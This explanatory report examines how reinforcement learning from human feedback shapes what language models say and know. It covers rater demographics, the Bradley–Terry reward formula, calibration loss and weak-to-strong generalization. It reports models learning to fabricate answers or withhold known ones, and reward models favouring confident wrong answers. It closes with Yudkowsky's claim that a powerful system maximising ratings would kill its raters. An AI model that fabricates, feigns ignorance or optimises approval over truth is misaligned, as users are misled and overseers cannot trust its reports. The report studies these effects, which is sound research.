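# Whose Knowledge of the World Does a Model Trained on Human Feedback Inherit?

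## What do human raters contribute to a model's training?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train them in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of human writing. In the second, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer they preferred. The second stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers are called raters, though much of the literature calls them annotators or labelers.

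A rater who mistakenly believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will probably prefer an answer that agrees, and training then pushes the model towards similar answers. The model may take on the rater's beliefs about the world in this way, or its knowledge may come from the text it was trained on, with the ratings shaping only how it answers. Which is closer to the truth depends a good deal on how the training works.

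### Learning from text

In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) write the goal as minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess is penalised heavily.

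Training a model to predict text produces the base model. Nobody marks sentences as true or false during this training, but the model still learns many facts because they help it predict text. For example, knowing some pharmacology helps it predict the end of a sentence about mixing warfarin, a blood thinner, with ibuprofen. The model also learns common misconceptions, because people write those down too.

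A base model makes a poor assistant. OpenAI researchers gave GPT-3, a base model from 2020, a piece of code and asked what a list in the code was for. GPT-3 answered the question in about half of its attempts, but in one it continued with four multiple-choice options, as if it were writing an exam. After training on human feedback, the model explained the list in two clear sentences, though the explanation was not quite correct.

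### From ratings to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training method that later developers adapted. The method turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types in), and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For each prompt, a rater then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers without ties gives 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

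Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries out, far more than a team of contractors could supply. So the researchers trained a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They obtained the numbers by fitting the raters' choices to a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

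P(A preferred to B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their rewards, and exp is the exponential function. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if A's reward is higher by 3. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

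The only human judgments used to fit the reward model are raters' choices between answers. If raters consistently pick the wrong answer about a drug, the best-fitting reward model gives that answer the higher score. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of rewards, so a principled disagreement between two raters looks the same as one rater choosing inconsistently.

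In the last step the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Left alone, this process tends to find odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier behaviour. For each prompt, training tries to maximise the average of

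r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where y is an answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability the model gave to y before reinforcement learning, π(y | x) is the probability it gives to y now, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers call π the policy. The best possible policy has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Substitution shows that the average to be maximised equals β log Z(x), which training cannot change, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the right-hand side. That divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and reaches its minimum of zero when they match, so this policy is the best.

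In the ideal outcome of RLHF, the model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with raters' predicted approval, then rescaled. When β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, is large, the old probabilities dominate, while a small β puts nearly all the probability on the answers with the highest predicted approval. How much of a model's knowledge comes from each factor depends on the actual values of these quantities.

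Real training only approximates this optimum. In InstructGPT, π₀ was a model already trained to imitate the contractors' written answers, so it already reflected human judgment. Textbook versions often use the base model as π₀ instead. Reinforcement learning for the main InstructGPT models also included training on ordinary text, because models trained without it had lost some skill at reading comprehension and translation.

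Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It adjusts the model's probabilities directly, using the raters' choices between pairs of responses. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers disclose about six families of models, Chalkidis (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 had switched to DPO.

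For the largest InstructGPT model, imitation and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Yet raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

### Who does the rating

The ratings for InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to figures Chalkidis collected, just over half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI chose them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on trial rankings.

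The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two answers at random. To save money, most comparisons went to a single rater, so there was usually no second rater to catch a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the raters. The models predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time. A reward model therefore learns mostly what raters have in common, which could include their shared mistakes.

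Some of the instructions are directly relevant to truth. The researchers generally told raters to skip prompts they lacked the expertise for. This kept some ignorance out of the data and presumably left specialist subjects thinly covered. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

Outsiders know much less about the raters of current models. Chalkidis traces how developers disclosed less after the first reports, until the documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 did not explain how they used human ratings. Journalists describe a move towards hired professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, lists offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all get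 part-time experts through the San Francisco start-up Mercor, which has tens of thousands under contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, now earns nearly $1 billion a year from AI training at its current rate.

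The rating task has changed along with the people who do it. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor's contractors grading a model's financial memo or legal brief against a detailed rubric, which takes more than choosing the nicer answer. But hiring people does not guarantee human judgment. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media, under a headline saying that the "AI trainers" who rate answers for OpenAI cheated with AI.

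Users also rate answers, since some chat services show them two side by side and ask which is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) treats this as a source of far more data than paid raters could produce, but with no control over quality. Votes on public forums have also been used as ratings. Anthropic began training its 2022 reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with upvotes as the sign of preference. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question usually does not know the answer, so a thumbs-up is rather weak evidence that the answer is right.

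Other models do a growing share of the grading. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes AI graders that work from nearly the same written guidelines as the human raters, plus up to eight worked examples. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed with one another on close to 80% of 300 comparisons, while AI graders agreed with one another on more than 90%. The AI graders were not necessarily more accurate, since models that learned from much the same text could easily make the same mistakes. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), which is about data labelling in general, recommends saving scarce expert effort for the difficult cases. In mathematics and programming, developers also rely heavily on automatic checks of whether an answer is correct, so the reward need not depend on a rater's opinion.

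### What a rating is for

Whether a rating counts as a mistake depends on the role the rater was meant to play. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, such as whether an answer sounds too excited. A designer who disagrees with a rating overrules it. In the evidence role, a rating gives the designers a reason to believe something, and it would be irrational for them to ignore it just because they had thought otherwise. In the authority role, raters make the decision themselves, like a small legislature drawn from the public, and their verdict counts because of whom they represent. Coyne suggests this role for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election.

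Coyne classifies InstructGPT mainly as extension, because its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Anthropic's work from the same year let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which looks more like a request for evidence.

A rating can be mistaken about the world only in the evidence role, a fairly direct inference from Coyne's scheme. A rater who extends the designers' judgment badly has misjudged the designers. A rater who exercises authority may decide unfairly or unwisely, but there is no independent fact for the decision to match.

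Raters in the evidence role can be wrong in different ways. Suppose one rater judges whether a joke is offensive to a particular community, and another judges whether two drugs interact. The joke is offensive to the community if its members think it is, so a large and fair sample of them settles the question. Warfarin and ibuprofen interact regardless of what anyone thinks, so a unanimous panel could be wrong about them, and adding more people helps only if those people know something about drugs. Coyne therefore wants representative raters for questions of offensiveness, and raters with relevant expertise for questions such as whether a dose is correct.

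The extension role also involves getting facts right, because designers generally want factual answers to be correct. Coyne allows for this, saying that where designers want to track an objective standard, the pipeline should choose raters who can track it. Screening raters for agreement with the designers makes sense for judging tone, but for pharmacology it risks selecting people who share the designers' ignorance.

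In practice, one ranking often combines judgments about several qualities. OpenAI asked its raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and raters could prefer an answer about a dose because it was correct, because it was polite, or because it looked like what OpenAI wanted. The reward model learns a single score from all of these reasons. Coyne would rather have separate ratings and pipelines for each quality. That costs more and, as Coyne admits, leaves open how to weigh the qualities when they conflict. A single score also weighs them, though nobody chose the weights deliberately.

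### Reference, knowledge and speech

Suppose a trained model tells a user that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. If "warfarin" in its output refers to the drug, the model has made a false claim about it, but if the word refers to nothing, the model has made no claim about the drug. Philosophers call this relation between a word and a thing "reference", and it can hold even when someone says something false about the thing.

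The model may have learned from medical writing that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and it may still encode that information internally. But if raters preferred reassuring answers, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to give them, whatever it had learned.

The training formulas use human ratings only as rewards for answers, and these rewards change only the probabilities of answers. Ratings therefore directly affect what a model says, and could affect what it knows or what its words refer to only through that change in what it says. Showing that they have either indirect effect requires a separate argument.

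## How much of what a model knows comes from its raters?

Very little of a model's knowledge can come from ratings alone, because a ranking carries little information. A rater who ranks nine answers chooses one of 362,880 possible orders. Identifying that order takes log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts when they trained InstructGPT. Even if every ranking had covered nine answers, the raters could have supplied at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, which is far less than one phone photo.

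GPT-3, the model the raters were correcting, has room for far more information than their ratings could carry. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on artificial sets of facts and found that they can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (one of the internal numbers that training adjusts). At that rate, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could hold about 350 billion bits, more than 500,000 times the limit for the ratings. This ratio is a rough calculation made for this report from published figures, and it compares two upper limits. GPT-3 probably stored less than it had room for, but even if it used only a hundredth of its capacity, the ratio would still exceed 5,000. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites another estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would make the ratio larger.

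The raters probably contributed well under 610,000 bits, because part of every ranking reflects one person's taste or carelessness. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If either answer in a pair is equally likely to win, that rate means one rater's choice gives only about 0.15 bits of information about another's, out of a possible 1.

Reinforcement learning doesn't get around this limit, because anything the reward model's scores convey about the raters comes from the original rankings. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that a model learns about one bit per episode, meaning one attempted answer and its score, whereas imitating a written answer provides information at every token. On this estimate, a training run with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems supplied at most 320,000 bits, and the 5.3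 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, supplied at most 5.3 million. Neither run used human ratings, but much the same limit applies when a rater gives one score per answer. The company also found that adjusting about 3 million added parameters worked as well in reinforcement learning as adjusting all 8 billion of a model's own.

### How a few bits can change many answers

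It takes only one bit of information to choose between two sets of answers that a model has already learned. If a model has learned both popular belief and what the textbooks say, and raters reliably prefer popular belief, the model may change its answers to thousands of questions, including many that no rater ever saw.

The formula for the best policy shows how strong the effect can be on a single question. Suppose a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The base model gives the true answer with probability 80% and otherwise gives the false one, so the odds on the true answer are 4 to 1. But 70% of raters prefer the false answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the false answer's reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training multiplies the odds on the true answer by exp(−0.85/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. At β = 1, the odds fall from 4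 to about 1.7, so the probability of the true answer falls from 80% to 63%. The table also shows the result if 70% of raters prefer the true answer instead.

| β | Probability of the true answer if 70% of raters prefer the false one | Probability of the true answer if 70% of raters prefer the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 96% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | over 99.99% |

The false answer becomes more likely than the true one when β falls below about 0.61. At 0.1, the model almost never gives the true answer, even though 30% of raters preferred it. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and a reward model won't have learned the split of opinion this precisely on every question. Still, the example shows how a model can stop giving the true answer about knuckles even though it has learned nothing new about joints.

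### What survives inside the model

A model that now gives the false answer about knuckles may have lost the fact, or it may still encode it.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama 3.1 and Mistral models before and after post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. They gave the models simple true and false statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its output. They then subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and called the result a truthfulness direction.

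This direction hardly changed between the Llama base model and the finished model. When applied to the finished model's activations, a classifier built from the base model's direction sorted true from false statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a classifier built from the finished model itself. On miscellaneous facts, the accuracies were 80.9% and 82.5%. Adding the base model's direction to the finished model's activations also changed the finished model's answers from "false" to "true" about as well as adding its own direction did.

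When Du and colleagues added the finished Llama model's own refusal direction, the model refused every harmless request they tried. When they added the base model's refusal direction instead, it refused only 8%. Post-training had therefore built or rebuilt the mechanism for refusing requests, but mostly reused the base model's mechanism for telling true from false.

These results fit the idea that feedback mainly changes a model's output. But Du and colleagues used short, uncontroversial statements, which few raters would get wrong. A model might retain a fact less well if raters persistently mark it down.

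### When the raters and the model know different things

InstructGPT's contractors wrote answers for the model to imitate, and these could contain facts it lacked. Raters might add to a model's knowledge this way, but John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that such answers teach the model to make things up.

As The Decoder reports the argument, suppose a contractor is asked to name the spin-off film about Han Solo and correctly writes "Solo". If the title was missing from the model's pretraining data, the example teaches the model to produce a plausible title whether or not it has one stored. Had the data included the title, the same example would have taught the model to report what it had stored. The contractor usually can't tell which case applies.

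The reverse mismatch teaches a model to withhold answers it has. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and considered a model that learns by copying another model's answers. The copying model may learn to say "I don't know" where the other model lacked the answer, even if the copying model has it. The same would presumably happen if a contractor wrote that nobody knows the cause of a disease and the model had learned the cause from medical papers.

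Goldberg concluded that truthful models need reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes its own answers. Invented answers are usually wrong, so they score badly in the long run, but only if whoever scores them can recognise an invention. Schulman acknowledged that human approval rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". A rater who has never heard of a film may well prefer a confident made-up title to an admission that the model doesn't know.

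Readers of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's own results suggested the opposite. InstructGPT models trained only by imitation made things up less often than both the base models and the models trained with reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI measured this on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the facts are in the prompt. Schulman and Goldberg were concerned with questions that a model must answer from memory.

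In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a Google base model factual questions, each many times, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then trained copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and answers with different proportions of unknown facts. The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As they learned the unknown facts, they became worse at answering other questions.

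One copy of the model, trained only on unknown facts until it had learned them all, correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that the base model had reliably got right. Earlier in training, before it had learned many of the new facts, it had answered 95.6% of them correctly. Developers can therefore avoid most of the loss by stopping early, but the model then also misses most of the new facts.

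A second study from the same year, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024), found that when a model is asked about something it doesn't know, its wrong answers tend to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar examples in training. If those answers are "I don't know", the model can learn to give that answer too. This is close to what Schulman's account predicts.

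Later work suggests that learning to answer without knowledge explains only part of the harm from new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models which countries a set of fictional places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Both kinds were equally unknown, so both should have done harm if this were the only cause. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that new facts do harm mostly by interfering with stored facts about similar things.

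Kaplan and colleagues' experiment measured the loss of facts the model already had, while Schulman's example is about inventing facts it never had, so both effects could be real. They also found a fairly simple way to reduce the loss, by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier answers. This cut the drop in accuracy in their main experiment from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

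Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured the mismatch in real training data, a collection of crowd-sourced conversations. They broke the written answers into separate claims and tested whether a small base model could recall each one. It could recall about 79% of the claims that called for factual knowledge. When they removed the claims it could not recall before training, the share of supported claims in the model's biographies rose from 36% to 56%. But the model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies requested, compared with 4 before, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. Almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the model trained on the unfiltered data had made things up.

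### What happens to confidence

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are correct. Base models are often fairly well calibrated, and post-training tends to make them less so.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five open models 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which a model assigned a probability of at least 95%. Each model made between 38 and 104 confident errors before post-training and between 560 and 2,061 after it, which was 10 to 35 times as many for each model.

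Those factors make the change look somewhat worse than it was, because the finished models also gave many more confident answers that were correct. The published counts show that when the base models were at least 95% confident, they were right 96% to 97% of the time. After post-training, that fell to between 74% and 89%. The finished models also answered fewer questions correctly overall.

Some of the difference came from the chat format Huang and colleagues used to question the finished models. When they gave three of these models the same plain prompts as their base versions, the finished models still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often. The paper gives inconsistent counts for some models, so its exact ratios deserve little weight, but all of them show an increase.

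The policy formula suggests one reason for the overconfidence. In the knuckle example with β at 0.1, the model ended up almost certain of whichever answer 70% of raters preferred, although it had started at 80% and nearly a third of the raters disagreed. Its final probability is no longer a good guide to how likely the answer is to be correct. Raters, or the reward models that stand in for them, may also rate confident answers higher whether or not they are right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often do this.

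Raters are not the only reason models guess when they don't know the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that rule, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know."

It is less clear whether the model still encodes its earlier uncertainty. Huang and colleagues tried to detect errors by asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers varied in meaning. This worked reasonably well for base models but was barely better than chance for finished ones, which often repeated the same false answer. But *BaseCal* (2026) describes recovering calibrated confidence from a finished model's internal activations. If this works broadly, the model still encodes some of its earlier uncertainty after post-training, even when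 its answers don't show it.

### What reward models and AI graders inherit

A reward model begins as a language model, so it has already learned a great deal before it sees any ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of that learning carries over in ten reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. In the new study, Llama-based models generally ranked words about achievement higher, while Gemma-based models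 ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models differed in the same way before they became reward models.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models to see whether more ratings would remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Roughly 100,000 or more comparisons largely removed it, but did not close the gap between either family and a third, Alibaba's Qwen.

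These are differences in values, and Christian and colleagues didn't test for factual errors, but those probably carry over in much the same way. Human comparisons cover only a tiny part of medicine, so a reward model scoring an answer about a drug that no rater considered relies almost entirely on what its base model learned. Kang and colleagues found that false information from a reward model can seriously undermine reinforcement learning meant to make long answers more factual.

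Even when β in the policy formula is small, the raters don't fully control the result, because the reward itself comes partly from pretraining. InstructGPT's reward model was a smaller version of GPT-3, so a misconception common in GPT-3's training text could have affected both the answers and the scores.

An AI grader that works from written instructions may depend even more on its base model, because no set of human comparisons has adjusted it for the task. A reference answer helps, but *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a weaker grader may still accept a long wrong answer as correct and so mislead the model being trained. Grading is especially risky in specialist subjects. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test of AI models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models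 averaged under 40% for legal reasoning, and an AI grader's marks differed substantially from those of human assessors. Newer models would presumably do better.

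## Can a model become more accurate than its raters?

A model trained on ratings can become more accurate than any of its raters if they make different mistakes. A simple vote shows why. Suppose nine raters each pick the correct one of two answers 70% of the time, and one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(9−k), summed over k from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90

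C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of nine. The majority vote is right 90% of the time, although no rater is right more than 70% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

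Now suppose the question is about cracking knuckles, and a common misconception leaves each rater only a 30% chance of being right. The same formula gives the majority a 10% chance, and adding more raters pushes that towards zero. Voting therefore reduces independent error, which raters make for unrelated reasons, but amplifies shared error, which most of them make in the same direction.

Real sets of questions mix ones that most raters get right with ones that most get wrong because they share a misconception. If each rater has a 70% chance of being right on 80 out of 100 questions and a 30% chance on the other 20, a single rater gets 62 right on average, and a majority vote of nine independent raters gets about 74. Even an unlimited number of raters would get only 80, because the majority would be wrong on the 20 misconception questions.

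RLHF works somewhat like a vote, because a reward model learns from many people's choices on similar questions, which averages over their individual mistakes.

How independent are real judges? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

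k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Their majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items, when independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and independence predicts fewer than one.

Human panels did better on this measure, equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but the comparison is biased in their favor. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it was the most common choice among 100 human annotators, so a misconception that most of them shared would count as correct.

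### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Training a model on many people's choices can produce a kind of majority vote, even when nobody has organised one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on games from the chess site Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next move from text, without seeing the players' ratings or the rules of chess.

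The result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible outputs. At temperature 1, it picks each move with the probability it predicted. At temperature τ, it first raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1, so a low temperature favours the most likely move. Suppose 40% of players in a position find the best move, and 30% choose each of two blunders. At temperature 1, the model blunders 60% of the time, as the players do. At 0.1, it plays the best move about 90% of the time.

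Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 can't beat the best player in its data, because it performs like an average of them all. At a temperature of 0.001, though, two chess models, one trained on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, both reached a rating of around 1500 in games against the program Stockfish. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

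The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data had too little variety. In common positions, moves varied most in the 1000 dataset, less in the 1300 dataset and least in the 1500 dataset. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. This is a plausible guess, but it rests on only three datasets. They also caution that the models removed errors, and that there was no evidence they found ideas a human expert could not.

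RLHF penalizes a model for drifting from the original model, and the weight of that penalty, β, acts much like a sampling temperature. If the original model gives two answers equal probability and a share p of raters prefers the first, the best policy gives the first answer odds of (p / (1 − p))^(1/β), exactly the odds from sampling the raters' own choices at temperature β. A small β therefore turns ratings into something close to a majority vote, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

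### Learning from people who know different things

Even if most people share a misconception, a model might do better by learning from the few who know the subject. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection and the chess effect skill denoising. Their third category, skill generalization, covers questions that nobody in the training data could answer. To test all three, they invented a large set of linked facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on text generated from the experts' beliefs.

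For denoising, each expert was right about a given fraction of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right. In the knuckle example, 30% was too low, but here the experts' mistakes were scattered over many wrong answers, so the right answer could be the most common one without a majority. A rater who compares two answers has only one way to be wrong, so the mistakes can't scatter.

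Skill selection depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who knew 1% or 10% of the facts and varied how closely they kept to their own subjects. When enough experts mostly kept to their subjects, the model became almost perfectly accurate. OpenAI's instruction that InstructGPT's raters should skip prompts beyond their expertise helps create the same condition for ratings, which would be lost if everyone had to rate everything.

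Generalization, which required combining facts from different experts, was harder. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another might know who governs that place, but neither knows who governs the person's birthplace. A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It answered more than 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step. The experts made no mistakes, so the test measured how well a model combines knowledge, not whether it can correct errors.

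### Strong models taught by weak ones

In these experiments the models learned almost everything they knew about the task from the people or simulated experts they imitated, but raters train a model that has already learned a great deal from text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) created an artificial version of that situation at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

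They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on the labels of a small model, its supervisor. The ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed half the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

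| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers (from about 25% to nearly 80% with the widest gap in size) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the gap in size was small | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
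| Predicting the human ratings used for ChatGPT | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Extra training on the text of the rated answers (roughly 10 to 20 points more) |

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. The result was weakest for ratings, the task closest to RLHF. An answer to that task counted as correct if it matched the human raters, so even a student with a perfect score would have reproduced any mistakes the raters shared.

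The language results may be too optimistic, because the large models had probably seen similar questions, with answers, during pretraining. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by using an image model pretrained without labels as the student. The supervisor was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%, a PGR of about 42%.

Students also learned their supervisors' errors. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to copy those errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that training should stop before the student overfits to the supervisor's labels.

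Several later methods try to give the student some choice about which labels to follow. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to recognise questions the strong model could already answer, and used the model's own answers for those. On three benchmarks, this method beat the alternatives they tried. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a student that learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors. It usually gave the most weight to the best one without being told which that was. But students with weak supervisors still do worse than models trained on correct labels, according to the review of earlier work in *Trust Functions* (2026), and confidently wrong labels can derail training when the test questions differ from the training ones.

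Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out which errors get through to a simplified student, one whose predictions depend linearly on its labels. They split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, e₁, and a part it can't, e₂. The average squared errors are then

supervisor: |e₁|² + |e₂|²

student: A + |e₁|²

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits e₁ in full and filters out e₂, so it beats its supervisor only if |e₂|² is larger than A. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 can produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on which kind of error they make.

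If this carries over to language models, they would filter out few misconceptions, because a model that has learned to predict the writing of millions of people can probably represent most of what those people wrongly believe.

Li and Cai also show that disagreement between supervisors can't reveal an error they all share. If every supervisor's estimate is too high by 3, their labels look exactly like those of perfect supervisors in a world where the true value is 3 higher. Telling the two worlds apart requires other information, such as a few labels known to be correct.

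### Are human errors like random noise?

People who are optimistic about rater error often rely on older experiments with image recognition. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11% of the labels were right, yet the best network was more than 90% accurate. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain networks can become as accurate as possible, given enough data, if the probability of random relabelling is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories. If biased ratings acted like this noise, they should do only modest harm.

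Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of mainstream approaches to AI safety, replied to this kind of optimism in a 2022 essay. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns to predict their ratings accurately will learn the errors too. He also concluded that a powerful enough system that maximised those ratings would kill the raters.

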